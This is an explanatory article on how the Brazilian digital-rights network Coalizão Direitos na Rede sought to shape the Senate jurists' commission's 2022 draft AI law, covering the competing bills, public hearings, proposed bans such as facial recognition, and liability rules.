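# Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the Brazilian Senate's Commission of Jurists on Artificial Intelligence, 2022

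## The commission of jurists, the coalition and the bills before the Senate in 2022

The Commission of Jurists on Artificial Intelligence (CJSUBIA in Portuguese) was a temporary body of Brazil's Federal Senate. Its 18 legal experts wrote a draft law on artificial intelligence between February and December 2022, and the president of the Senate later filed Bill 2338/2023 based on their report. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a Brazilian network of organisations that defend digital rights, tried to influence the draft. Speakers from several member organisations appeared at the commission's public hearings, and the coalition made a written submission on 30 June 2022. It is hard to tell whether this changed the bill, because the commission heard many other people and some of its own members already held similar views.

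### The three bills

A bill that passes one house of Brazil's Congress goes to the other for review. The Senate can propose a substitute bill (*substitutivo*) to replace one from the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber then decides which of the two goes to the president for signature, as Paulo Rená, a researcher at the Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS), explains in IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022). The commission's job was to prepare a single substitute for three bills.

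The most important of these bills was Bill 21/2020, which Deputy Eduardo Bismarck filed in February 2020. The Chamber passed a version by Deputy Luísa Canziani on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The bill had made no progress for much of the time between. A speaker in a 2021 session of the Senado Federal noted that it had only recently begun to advance, and was already under the urgency procedure, which lets deputies skip the usual intervals and formalities. García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, a study of public participation in the commission's work, found that the Chamber held only three public hearings on the bill. Before the vote, the coalition had complained about the pace,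 contrasting a few months of debate with the four years that went into Brazil's internet law.

The Chamber approved a short bill of ten articles, mostly lists of foundations, principles and guidelines. The foundations include the freedom of business models, free competition and harmony with existing data protection and consumer law (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023). Bismarck defended this brevity when the commission first met. He told the members that he had deliberately written a bill of principles and had not tried to foresee everything AI might involve; he wanted Brazil to develop the technology, register patents and grow richer from it. This approach has some merit. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who chaired the commission, warned at the same meeting that it is risky to answer questions nobody has yet asked.

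A law made only of principles gives an authority very little to enforce. Bill 21/2020 created no AI regulator, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) argued in its submission that adding one would have achieved nothing, because the bill set no specific obligations or penalties. The university FGV (2022) also raised the lack of penalties in a technical note on an earlier text of the bill. Rená was much harsher, calling the text a tragedy. He thought it was deliberately thin, since fewer legal rules leave companies freer to do as they like.

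The bill's treatment of liability drew separate criticism. Under *fault-based liability*, victims receive compensation only if they prove that the defendant was at fault. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays, even if they were careful. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated, a fault-based rule requires the patient to show that the developer or the hospital did something wrong, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the tool works. With strict liability, the patient need only show the harm and its cause. Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), another law firm's summary, describes fault-based liability as the bill's general rule. Strictly, the clause was an instruction to public authorities about the liability rules they would make, and it allowed for exceptions in other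 laws. The consumer code, which has its own liability regime, would therefore still have governed many cases.

The other two bills began in the Senate. Senator Styvenson Valentim filed Bill 5051/2019 in September 2019, and García and Venturini identify it as the first Brazilian bill specifically about AI. Its principles resembled those in the OECD's AI recommendation, which Brazil had endorsed that May. No committee took up the bill until the commission did. Bill 872/2021 also proposed principles and an ethical framework for the use of AI. All three bills were similarly general, so merging them would only have produced another list of principles.

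### The commission

Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022 through Act 4/2022. It was to help draft a substitute bill, which senators could accept, change or ignore. The chair, Cueva, is a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law. The rapporteur, who steers the drafting, was Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília. The other 16 members included Miriam Wimmer, who worked at the data protection authority (ANPD), and Danilo Doneda, who died before the commission finished its work.

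The commission held its installation meeting on 30 March and had 120 days from then to finish. Its first timetable put the hearings in April and May, an international seminar in June and the end of work on 12 August. On 14 July, a second act of the Senate president added 120 days and moved the deadline to 7 December, according to the commission's report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). The members approved the report unanimously on 1 December and delivered it on 6 December.

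After the hearings, the jurists split the drafting among five subgroups. Bruno Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and impact assessment, and Mariana Valente coordinated the one on measures to encourage innovation. Risk categories and impact assessment recur throughout the debate. A risk-based law imposes heavier duties on AI uses that can do more harm, and it may ban those in the highest category, *unacceptable risk*. An *impact assessment* is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people's rights, made before and during the system's use.

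Two commissioners may have belonged to organisations in the coalition, Bioni to Data Privacy Brasil and Valente to InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology. The commission's report lists both jurists without employers, however, and neither named one at the first meeting. Senado Federal does confirm that Bioni thanked Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, two researchers at Data Privacy Brasil's research association, for helping his subgroup. Staff of a coalition member therefore assisted with the part of the draft that dealt with risk.

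Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the record of the 30 March meeting, shows that several commissioners were already dissatisfied with the bills before them. Clara Iglesias Keller wanted rights that went beyond statements of principle, and a way for people to contest the use of AI systems. Valente asked whether some uses, such as facial recognition in public security, were dangerous enough to prohibit. Filipe Medon opposed a single liability rule for every kind of AI. Others, including Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra, put more weight on investment and growth, and Ana Frazão predicted that the members would agree on aims but disagree on means. The meeting took place three months before the coalition's written submission, so a match between the final draft and a coalition demand does not by itself show where the idea came from.

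### The coalition

Coalizão Direitos na Rede formed in June 2016, during the debate on a general data protection law and in reaction to bills that threatened to undo Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet. In June 2022 it listed 51 members. They included research centres such as InternetLab, IRIS and the Recife institute IP.rec, university groups in São Paulo and Brasília, and the consumer groups Idec and PROTESTE. AqualtuneLab, which works on race and technology, and Instituto Alana, which works on children's rights, were also members, as were community broadcasters, free-software groups and a hacker club. The membership lists vary slightly, and a coalition letter of April 2022 gives the total as 51 but names only 48. The numbered list from June is the safest guide to whether a given speaker came from a member organisation.

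In the same submission the coalition wrote that its members had taken an active part in making both the Marco Civil, which passed in 2014, and the general data protection law (LGPD) of 2018. The coalition was formed two years after the Marco Civil passed, so credit for that law can only go to the organisations that later formed the coalition. García and Venturini trace the network to groups that had learned to work together on the Marco Civil.

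The experience also gave them a standard for how Congress should proceed. The Ministry of Justice took online comments on the Marco Civil in two rounds in 2009 and 2010. The first drew more than 800 comments. In the second, people had 45 days to comment on each article of a draft and could see and rate others' comments. The bill reached Congress in 2011 and became law in 2014. The Chamber's three hearings on Bill 21/2020 looked meagre by comparison, and the coalition expected the Senate to do better.

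### The dispute over who sat on the commission

In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an open letter dated 23 February 2022, Coalizão Direitos na Rede welcomed the commission but objected to its composition. The coalition wrote that Pacheco had appointed no Black or Indigenous jurists and had not considered regional balance or the people whom AI systems affect. It objected on grounds of both fairness and competence, arguing that AI can reproduce discrimination by race, gender or class, and that a commission without members from the groups most exposed to it may fail to see the problem. It also called for computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to be included, because opacity and risk are not purely legal matters.

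The letter's two main requests were that Pacheco appoint more jurists, with attention to gender, region, race and ethnicity, and that the commission set up thematic groups of specialists and hold representative public hearings.

The commission was not enlarged. It had 18 members in February, and the names Cueva read out on 30 March are the same as those in the final report. This is partly because a Senate rule allows only people with legal training to sit on such a body. According to IRIS, the coalition knew of the rule and accepted it. The rule explains the absence of computer scientists, but it does not answer the complaint about race and region, because the coalition had asked for more jurists, whom the rule allowed.

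A second early request also failed. On 18 April Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) asked for a fourth bill, Valentim's Bill 5691/2019 on a national AI policy, to be added to the other three, but the commission's December report covered only the original three.

The coalition got the hearings it wanted, though perhaps not because it had asked for them. Rená presents them as the commission's response to the criticism. García and Venturini say the same but cite IRIS for it, so the claim rests on Rená alone, and he works for an organisation that belongs to the coalition. Consultation was already customary for Brazilian internet laws. When the commissioners praised the coming hearings on 30 March, none of them mentioned the letter. Cueva said that a wide range of divergent views was essential to the legitimacy of the whole discussion. The letter may well have affected who was invited, but it is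 harder to show that it led to the hearings themselves.

The hearings' broader and more diverse list of speakers partly satisfied some of the critics. Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a later joint statement by civil-society groups, describes the list as a partial solution to the problem of the commission's composition.

### The hearings

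The commission held 12 panels over four days. People could speak in person or by video, and the Senate's television channel broadcast every session live. The speaker numbers below are sums of the panel counts in García and Venturini.

| Date (2022) | Panels | Subjects | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 1–3 | What to regulate; models of regulation; principles | 15 |
| 29 April | 4–6 | Economic benefits; experience in particular sectors; degrees of risk and unacceptable risk | 16 |
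| 12 May | 7–9 | Bias and discrimination; technical reliability; transparency and human review | 13 |
| 13 May | 10–12 | Civil liability; supervision and the choice of regulator; impact assessments and other tools | 17 |

The commissioners chose which experts to invite, and at the first meeting Mendes asked her colleagues to nominate them by 8 April. Anyone else could send written comments, and the commission received 102.

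Academics were the largest group at the hearings. García and Venturini sorted the speakers by affiliation and counted people with two affiliations twice, which gave 26 entries for academia, 19 for the private sector, 13 for civil society and 5 for government. Civil society therefore had about a fifth of the entries, and the coalition's members are only part of civil society. (Jamila Venturini was herself a speaker on panel 7, for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group that is not on the coalition's list.)

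It is difficult to measure how far the hearings made up for the commission's lack of Black members. The commission said in its report that it had heard speakers of multiple racial and gender identities from different regions, but it gave no figures. Rená, who spoke for IRIS on the third panel, counted 60 speakers, 25% of them Black, which would be 15 people. He called the share low but a substantial advance, and did not explain how he arrived at the percentage. García and Venturini found 61 speakers but made no racial count, because the Senate had published no data on the speakers' race or gender and they were unwilling to guess.

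## What coalition members said at the public hearings

### Who spoke for the coalition

José Renato Laranjeira told the commission on 28 April that he represented both the coalition and the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN), a research and advocacy group for digital rights. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the official transcript of that day's hearing, is therefore a good guide to what the coalition said. The covering email from Coalizão Direitos na Rede shows that LAPIN's director, Cynthia Picolo, sent the coalition's written submission.

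Paulo Rená and Tarcízio Silva had looser ties to the coalition, and neither said he was presenting a position that the whole network had agreed on. Rená spoke for IRIS and mentioned that he also belonged to AqualtuneLab, and that both groups were in the coalition. Silva, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation and technology adviser at Ação Educativa, introduced himself on 12 May as a member of the coalition.

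Other people from member organisations appeared under those organisations' names. Fabro Steibel introduced himself as executive director of the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio) and offered his proposals as the institute's own. The programme in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 29 April lists Pedro Hartung of Instituto Alana on a panel that included child protection, and Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil and André Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec on the panel about degrees of risk and unacceptable uses. These speakers cannot all be assumed to speak for the coalition, and Steibel's emphasis differed considerably from Laranjeira's.

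### Why Laranjeira called the bill deregulation

Laranjeira called Bill 21/2020 a project of deregulation because, he argued, it would take away protection people already had. He said its principles were too vague to bring much benefit, and its provisions on transparency, liability and non-discrimination were narrower than the rights in the data protection law (LGPD) and the Civil Code. His criticism went further than that of many others, who complained that the bill did too little.

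Laranjeira gave two examples. The first was that the LGPD protects people when an automated decision affects their interests, whereas the bill required transparency only when a system affected fundamental rights. Someone offered worse loan terms by a system clearly has an interest at stake, but might struggle to show that the system had affected a fundamental right. The second was the bill's preference for fault-based liability. This example is weaker, because the bill allowed for exceptions in other laws and Laranjeira said he had no time to go through the clauses in detail.

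He also objected that the bill named no regulator and gave existing regulators no way of working together. He compared this with the court orders to block apps in Brazil, on which people were still waiting for a clear interpretation of the law. He thought the uncertainty would hurt companies as well as the public, since a firm cannot easily plan around rules without knowing who will interpret them.

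### Rights for every system, heavier duties for risky ones

The commission had asked Laranjeira's panel whether an AI law should rest on rights or on risk. Laranjeira wanted both, and used the LGPD as his model. Under that law, people have the same basic rights whenever someone processes their data, even if the risk is low. Riskier processing brings extra duties, such as an impact report. Laranjeira proposed that an AI law should likewise apply to every system, with stronger safeguards for riskier ones.

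The difference matters most for systems that legislators have classed as low-risk, because a law based purely on risk can leave people with few rights against such a system even if it later treats someone badly. Laranjeira wanted people to be able to demand information and an explanation, have decisions reviewed, and contest a system's use and effects. He also wanted a right to reasonable inferences, meaning that a system should not draw conclusions about people that the data cannot support. Developers and the organisations that apply their systems would have separate liability rules.

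Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper, also rejected a choice between rights and risk. He told the same panel that Brazil already had constitutional rights that applied to AI, so a law could not leave rights out. He thought it was too late for a law that contained only principles.

The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer disagreed with Laranjeira, though both favoured *responsive regulation*, in which the regulator's response becomes harsher if companies fail to cooperate. Laranjeira wanted binding rights and duties backed by escalating penalties, while Bialer wanted a law of principles that encouraged self-regulation, with state commands only if self-regulation failed. She warned against detailed rights because the same law would cover antibiotics and foods developed with AI, where discrimination is a remote concern.

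Bialer also opposed labelling whole sectors or technologies high-risk in advance, because this would ignore any safeguards a company had adopted. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed list, and Laranjeira's plan to analyse risk case by case would address part of it. Under his plan, however, people would keep their basic rights no matter how good the company's safeguards were.

#### The regulator

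Laranjeira argued for a central regulator to coordinate the sectoral ones, because AI systems cross the boundaries between agencies. Without a coordinator, two agencies might issue contradictory decisions, or a harm might fall outside every agency's remit. The central body would also oversee certifiers, standards organisations and auditors, with advice from a council drawn from several sectors and disciplines.

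He was less sure whether this body should be new or part of an existing institution. A new one might be ideal, he said, but there was little consensus on that. The data protection authority (ANPD) could take the job if the government restructured it considerably, although many problems with AI do not involve personal data. He pointed to Argentina and Mexico, where authorities responsible for access to information had also taken on data protection.

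When Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, asked how to coordinate the different agencies, Laranjeira added that the regulator would need data scientists and engineers as well as lawyers. Bialer could not see how a single body would find experts on health, electricity, telecommunications and the internet. Dora Kaufman, a professor at PUC-São Paulo, also preferred sectoral regulators, because they already know their fields and would only have to learn about AI. Hartmann instead wanted an independent agency just for AI.

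Laranjeira's proposal falls between these positions, and it had some support from industry. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo spoke on 29 April for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers. He said the law should settle the question of a central regulator, which could at least set basic rules and coordinate the sectoral agencies.

#### Explanations and bans

Another commissioner, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, asked what a right to an explanation would contain in practice. Laranjeira replied that the general clauses in data protection laws were insufficient. He suggested a procedure in which the regulator, within clear limits, decides what information must be provided about each kind of system, so the requirements for facial recognition would differ from those for a social network's recommendation system. For some systems the useful information is how much weight each factor carries, or what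 change in the facts would have produced a different result, and for others it is whether the training data represent the population.

Bialer thought detailed disclosure could expose trade secrets and help people evade systems that protect others' rights. She favored limiting explanations to a system's general criteria. Laranjeira's procedure allows such limits, but the regulator decides on them, not the company.

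He ended his presentation with uses of AI that the law might treat as unacceptable: predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring by government or companies, and emotion recognition. He said that predictive policing and facial recognition had already been shown to speed up the automation of inequality, and that emotion recognition lacked a scientific basis.

### Rená's five points

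Rená, the last speaker on 28 April, set out IRIS's view of Bill 21/2020 in five points. IRIS (2022) also sent the commission a written contribution.

He first said that the Chamber had ignored problems raised by civil society and academics, and that the Senate should not vote until it had consulted widely. He asked for a public consultation on the commission's text through e-Cidadania, the Senate's online participation portal. Loren Spíndola of ABES, the software companies' association, had made a similar request that morning, and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the chair, had told her that the commission would consider it in due course.

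Commissioner Fabricio da Mota Alves was less encouraging, telling Rená that the commission would cease to exist once it delivered its draft. The usual legislative process would follow under Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur for the bills. Mota Alves expected the public to have some opportunity to participate, including through amendments, though perhaps not through the consultation Rená had in mind. But amendments come from senators, and Rená wanted a stage at which anyone could comment on the text.

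Rená's second complaint was that the bill had little legal force. He described it as a law about future laws on AI. The bill referred to "acting agents" without making clear whether these were individuals or companies, or how suppliers differed from developers. This left it unclear whom its duties could be enforced against.

Third, he criticised the bill's principles. The Chamber had simplified the OECD's list and lost its reference to equity. The bill aimed only to mitigate discrimination, and Rená wanted the law to aim to eliminate it. Miriam Wimmer, who was moderating, asked him how to put this into the text. He proposed an explicit principle of anti-racism, along with wording from the Inter-American convention against racism, which Brazil had recently adopted by decree. Under his proposal, the law would prevent, prohibit and punish uses of AI whose purpose or effect was to deny people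 equal rights. Because this wording covered effect as well as purpose, a victim would not have to prove intent to discriminate.

Kaufman had just argued for more modest aims, saying that no law could remove all discrimination and that the human decisions AI replaces are biased too. Rená accepted that people would have to argue later about how far a principle of equality reached, but he said they would never get to that argument unless the law first included a commitment to equality.

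Fourth, Rená wanted strict liability for companies, which could then recover the compensation from whichever business in the supply chain was to blame. He said that nobody is obliged to work in AI, and that those who choose to innovate must accept responsibility for their mistakes. Otherwise the people harmed bear the cost, and in an unequal country they are often the least able to do so.

Hartmann had suggested a different arrangement earlier in the day, in which a company that followed verified rules of good practice would escape strict liability, even in consumer cases, but would still pay if it was at fault. He argued that AI systems are unpredictable by design, so the law should require careful methods rather than particular results. His scheme would give companies a good reason to submit to checks, but it could leave a person harmed by a careful company's system without compensation,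 which Rená wanted to avoid.

Finally, Rená objected to the lack of supervision. The bill called for the state to study the impact of new rules before making them, but did not require an impact assessment from the companies that developed or used AI. He also noted that the bill set no limits on the use of AI in public security.

Rená told Wimmer that a company should not offer a tool if it cannot explain why the tool discriminates. He cited Twitter's automatic cropping of photographs, which had cut out Barack Obama but kept a white dog. This sounds incompatible with the testimony of Kaufman, who had told the panel that opacity was unavoidable in deep learning, the technique behind most current systems. She said the commission should concentrate on what auditors could check, namely the variables developers choose and the data they use, which she believed had caused most of the serious harm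 so far.

Rená and Kaufman disagreed less than it seems. Rená was talking about tools that discriminate, and an audit of the kind Kaufman recommended might well find the cause without explaining every step of the model. If it did not, Rená would have withdrawn the tool. Kaufman thought the benefits to society could justify a system whose results nobody can fully explain. Commissioner Estela Aranha challenged her, arguing that social benefits could not simply override fundamental rights.

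### Silva on neutrality and racism

Bill 21/2020 listed the pursuit of neutrality among its principles. Silva's main argument, in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 12 May, was that this principle was based on a mistake, because people build their values into technology and its effects depend on where and how they use it. Silva argued that recognizing this in law would let the public debate what kind of technology the country wants, while treating technology as neutral would leave people to adapt to whatever companies produce.

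Two other speakers on Silva's panel gave examples of how something apparently neutral can discriminate. Denise Carvalho, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, described a study of three online image banks. A search for "family" returned pictures of white families, and the banks showed Black women alone more often than they showed white women alone. Silvio Almeida, of Instituto Luiz Gama and FGV, recalled a US Supreme Court case from the 1970s about an electricity company that used intelligence tests to decide promotions. The tests were the same for everyone, but they rewarded an education that segregated schools had denied to Black workers.

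The commission had heard the criticism of neutrality before Silva raised it. On 28 April Hartmann had said that anyone who demanded neutral AI did not know much about AI, and Tainá Junquilho of the University of Brasília had objected to the same clause, saying that developers can reduce bias but can never make the technology neutral. If the commissioners rejected the clause, the idea did not necessarily come from Silva.

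Silva's call for an explicit commitment to anti-racism in the law was more distinctive. He credited a coalition colleague, almost certainly Rená, with raising the idea earlier. This is the clearest sign in the testimony that two coalition members were pressing the same demand.

He backed it with a survey that a network of researchers had carried out with Ação Educativa's support. They asked 113 Black specialists from companies, government and civil society across Brazil about the main problems and opportunities that digital technology brought for the Black population. The leading concern was *epistemic racism*, the habit of ignoring what Black thinkers, activists and developers contribute. Silva cited the make-up of the commission as an example. The survey is evidence of what these specialists considered urgent, but it did not measure how often AI systems discriminate.

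Silva also wanted schools to teach students how AI affects society, not only train them for jobs. He reminded the commission that machine learning is one branch of AI. Older *expert systems* apply rules written by human specialists and are easier to control. He thought combining the two approaches could make AI easier to explain and give professionals a larger part in building it, for example psychologists in the case of a therapy app.

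On prohibited uses, he was more cautious than Laranjeira. He asked the commission to discuss bans or moratoria on facial recognition and other biometric tools in public spaces, but did not propose a text. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, which was not a coalition member, had already told the panel that high-risk systems should stay off the market until their makers could show they were safe. She also cited research by InternetLab, a coalition member, on Brazil's emergency payments during the pandemic. An algorithm had determined who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal, so many people who were refused had to go to court.

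### Innovation and the cost of regulation

Steibel agreed with Laranjeira that the law should distinguish between levels of risk, but he wanted it to do as much to promote useful AI as to restrain harmful AI. He proposed defining particular AI techniques in an annex, as the European Commission had done in its draft law, rather than relying on a single definition of AI. This would keep the law from covering low-risk or future techniques that did not need regulating. He also proposed a scale running from uses to prohibit to uses to encourage, and suggested that farming might be one to encourage.

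Laranjeira wanted the law to cover every AI system, while Steibel's annex would leave some techniques outside it. They were closer on bans. Steibel accepted a prohibited category, though he left open what it should contain. He said that Brazil's structural racism made facial recognition in policing a different question there than in Europe.

Camargo, speaking for industry, liked Steibel's approach and praised his example about driverless vehicles, which pose far less danger sowing seeds on a farm than driving through a city. Camargo warned that excessive obligations could make a low-risk technology too expensive for a factory to use, even where it would improve production or logistics. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he also asked for liability to depend on risk, citing a 2020 European Parliament resolution that applied fault-based liability to low-risk systems.

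The warning is plausible, but Camargo did not estimate the cost, which would depend largely on what the basic duties were. Having to answer questions from people affected by a system would presumably cost little where the system only schedules machines, but having to assess and document every system could cost much more.

Spíndola made a more general case for restraint. She said nobody could predict what AI would look like even a month ahead, so the law should set principles and leave regulators to control particular uses if needed. Her example was Linda, a Brazilian system that helps doctors detect breast cancer and was in the final stage of registration with the health regulator, Anvisa. Aranha questioned whether this was enough. She described an American cancer system trained on hypothetical cases written by doctors at one leading hospital, and asked what common standards an agency such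 as Anvisa would use to judge a system's reliability.

Caroline Tauk, a federal judge, gave probably the most developed defence of Bill 21/2020. She had helped Eduardo Bismarck's team write the original version and worked on FGV's technical note about the bill. She argued that AI systems differ too much for ten or fifteen articles to regulate them all. The European proposal ran to more than a hundred pages and had already taken three years. She therefore wanted Brazil to enact principles and let each sector work out the details through supervised self-regulation, in which public bodies set the framework and organisations write their own rules within it. The courts had already done something similar with a 2020 resolution on the ethical use of AI.

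Tauk based her position partly on the time available. She said a full system of risk management would need many more months than the commission had, as well as a more varied membership. But she also warned that unclear wording would leave 18,000 judges to decide what the law meant. This warning is a strong argument against a law of broad principles and is similar to Rená's complaint about undefined terms.

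### How the commissioners responded

Several speakers wanted the commission to have more than its original 120 days. Laranjeira called the deadline a serious concern, and Venturini asked directly for an extension. Kaufman pointed out that such commissions usually had 180 days. The commission got an extension in July, but so many people had asked for one that it would be hard to credit the coalition with it.

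The commissioners' questions are also difficult to interpret. Mendes asked her panel what in the existing bills would actually reduce risk, and Wimmer invited Rená to turn his concerns into legal text. Both sound receptive to the coalition's criticisms, but some commissioners had held similar views since their first meeting, and a moderator may ask for details just to get a clearer answer. The transcripts show who made each argument to the commission, but they give little sign of anyone changing their mind. Wederson Advincula Siqueira was one of the few commissioners to describe how the testimony affected him. He declined to ask questions on the first afternoon because, he said, he now had many more doubts than when he arrived.

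## The coalition's written demands and the commission's draft law

The coalition's working group on AI sent its submission on 30 June 2022, after the hearings had ended and six weeks after the drafting subgroups were formed. The commission's final report gives 10 June as the deadline for written contributions, but the commission accepted the coalition's submission anyway and numbered it 92.

The submission's headings largely follow the work plan the commission had approved on 30 March, several of them word for word. The commission would therefore have dealt with subjects such as data mining and human intervention even without the submission, so only the positions taken on those subjects can suggest the coalition's influence.

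The draft law of December 2022 largely addresses Coalizão Direitos na Rede's complaint that Bill 21/2020 had principles but no means of enforcing them. It has 45 articles and gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system. It also places duties on *providers*, who develop systems, and *operators*, who use them, with heavier duties for high-risk systems. An authority could fine a company up to 50 million reais per infraction or suspend its system.

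### Uses to ban

The coalition argued that the law should ban uses of AI whose risks are too hard to avoid, reduce or compensate for. It named five: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. The draft law bans uses in a category called *excessive risk*, but Article 14 lists only three: subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and social scoring by public authorities.

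The draft law's ban on social scoring is narrower than the one the coalition proposed. The coalition objected to any system that rates people's trustworthiness by their conduct or personality and unfairly limits their rights. Article 14 covers only a universal score that a public authority uses to decide access to goods, services or public programmes, and only when that use is illegitimate or disproportionate. A company could score its customers in the same way without breaking the ban.

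The coalition treated emotion recognition as a form of manipulation and repeated Laranjeira's objection that it has no scientific basis. Article 7 requires only that people exposed to such a system be told about it. If the coalition was right about the science, telling people does little good, because it doesn't make the system more accurate. Article 9 offers some help afterwards by letting people contest significant decisions that rest on statistically unreliable methods.

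Article 17 of the draft law classes predictive policing as high-risk, so the police could use it if they met the extra duties on testing, documentation and impact assessment. The coalition had argued that these systems learn from opaque and racist data and have no proven benefit for public safety.

The draft law has no article on autonomous weapons, and the commission's explanatory statement does not mention them. The coalition had raised the subject, as had Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told the commission's international seminar in June that algorithms should not be allowed to kill people. When the commission approved the text, Juliano Maranhão said it had confined itself to relations between providers, operators, users and the people affected, according to the Senate's transcript of 1 December. Weapons may have fallen outside that scope, though his examples of omissions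 were the environment, employment and investment.

The EU's proposed AI Act of 2021 explains much of this pattern. It already contained the three bans in Article 14 of the commission's draft, treated predictive policing as high-risk, required only notice of emotion recognition and excluded military systems. The coalition cited the proposal when it described manipulation and social scoring. The commission mostly declined the coalition's requests that went beyond the European text.

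One exception is the regulator's power to ban further uses as they appear. The coalition wanted this power, and Article 18 grants it, subject to a public consultation, a hearing and a study of the likely effects. The EU proposal let the European Commission extend the list of high-risk uses, but a new ban would have needed new legislation. The coalition may have influenced this provision of the draft law, although giving a regulator power to update a list is not unusual.

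### Facial recognition in public spaces

The coalition's case for this ban was mainly about policing. It said that facial recognition is less accurate for some racial groups, so the police will wrongly identify more of their members. It also described a feedback loop in which the police collect more data on the groups they already watch most closely, and systems trained on those data direct still more police attention to the same groups. The coalition concluded that the technology would contribute to the mass imprisonment of Black and vulnerable people.

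The commission set conditions instead. Under Article 15, the police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The use would also have to fall into one of three categories:

- the prosecution of crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years;
- the search for victims of crime or missing people;
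- crimes in progress.

The federal law would have to include safeguards against discrimination, and an official would have to review each match before anyone acted on it.

Article 15 would have worked as a moratorium, at least on paper, because no such use would be lawful until Congress passed the federal law. The coalition could have argued again for a ban when Congress debated that law.

But the conditions do not remove the coalition's main objection, because even when a judge authorises a search for one suspect, the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. The two-year threshold is also low, since simple theft carried a maximum of four years in 2022. It is unclear how the police would get a judge's authorisation in time for a crime already in progress. Article 15 does not apply outside public security, so a shopping centre's system would only be classed as high-risk under Article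 17, although the coalition's list of bans referred to public spaces in general.

The commission explained the rule only briefly, writing in its explanatory statement that many contributions had pointed to the high danger of these systems, which would therefore depend on a specific federal law. This explains the restriction but not why the commission stopped short of a ban. At the seminar, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a German legal scholar, had wanted to prohibit biometric surveillance of citizens, while Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum had argued that bans are not sustainable because moratoria are temporary. The EU proposal is again a likely model, as it combined a general prohibition with exceptions for missing people and serious crimes, subject to national law and prior authorisation.

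Civil society kept asking for a full ban. Commenting on a later text of the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argued that the exceptions defeated the purpose of the prohibition and would legalise much of what the police were already doing. It said that each false match violates someone's presumption of innocence and freedom of movement. It also complained that the text did not specify the level of risk, and therefore the duties, that applied to the permitted uses.

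The criticism of the exceptions also applies to the 2022 draft. The complaint about duties is weaker there because Article 17 lists biometric identification as high-risk, so the permitted uses would presumably have been subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

Another dispute was over which activities a ban covers. Article 14 of the 2022 draft prohibits putting a system into service and using it, but does not mention developing or selling it. This is inconsistent with Article 36, which provides penalties for developing and supplying excessive-risk systems. In comments with other groups on a later text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) asked for bans to cover development and distribution as well.

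### Liability

The coalition asked the commission to drop Bill 21/2020's general preference for fault-based liability. It argued mainly from the consumer code, which makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products. The coalition saw no technical reason to treat an AI system sold as a product differently from any other product, and it feared that a special rule for AI would weaken existing consumer protection.

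Its second argument came from competition law. Pricing software used by several shops could learn to keep prices high together without any manager ordering it, or perhaps even knowing about it. Under a fault-based rule, the managers could say that the algorithm made the decision and they did nothing wrong. The coalition thought companies might make this defence sincerely, and that it would sometimes be true, so it wanted the law to set objective criteria for AI-related competition offences instead of relying on what managers knew.

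Article 27 gives the coalition most of what it wanted on liability. Providers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems are strictly liable, each in proportion to their part in the harm. For other systems, the draft law presumes fault, so the company must prove it was not to blame. Article 29 leaves the consumer code in force. The commission did not adopt the proposal on competition offences, and free competition appears only among the draft law's general foundations.

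The result is less generous to victims than the strict liability Rená demanded in all cases, but the written submission had not gone that far. It objected to making fault the *general* rule for AI. The result is still weak for people who are not consumers, because if each company pays only for its own part in the harm, a victim may have to pursue several companies and argue about their shares.

The two-level structure had other possible sources. The European Parliament resolution that Camargo had cited at the hearings also reserved strict liability for high-risk systems. Eike Gräf of the European Commission told the June seminar about a planned directive that would ease the burden of proof for victims.

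### Text and data mining

On copyright, the coalition sided with AI developers. It wanted to keep a clause of Bill 21/2020 that allowed them to carry out text and data mining on protected works without breaching copyright, as long as this did not affect the normal exploitation of the works. *Text and data mining* is the automated analysis of large collections of material to find patterns, and developers depend on it to train AI.

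The coalition gave the example of Helder Nakaya, an immunologist who used photographs of parasites to train a system that detects disease with an ordinary microscope. Smaller laboratories could then make the diagnosis. If copyright covered this use, Nakaya would have had to trace the owner of every photograph and pay for a licence, which might have made the research impossible.

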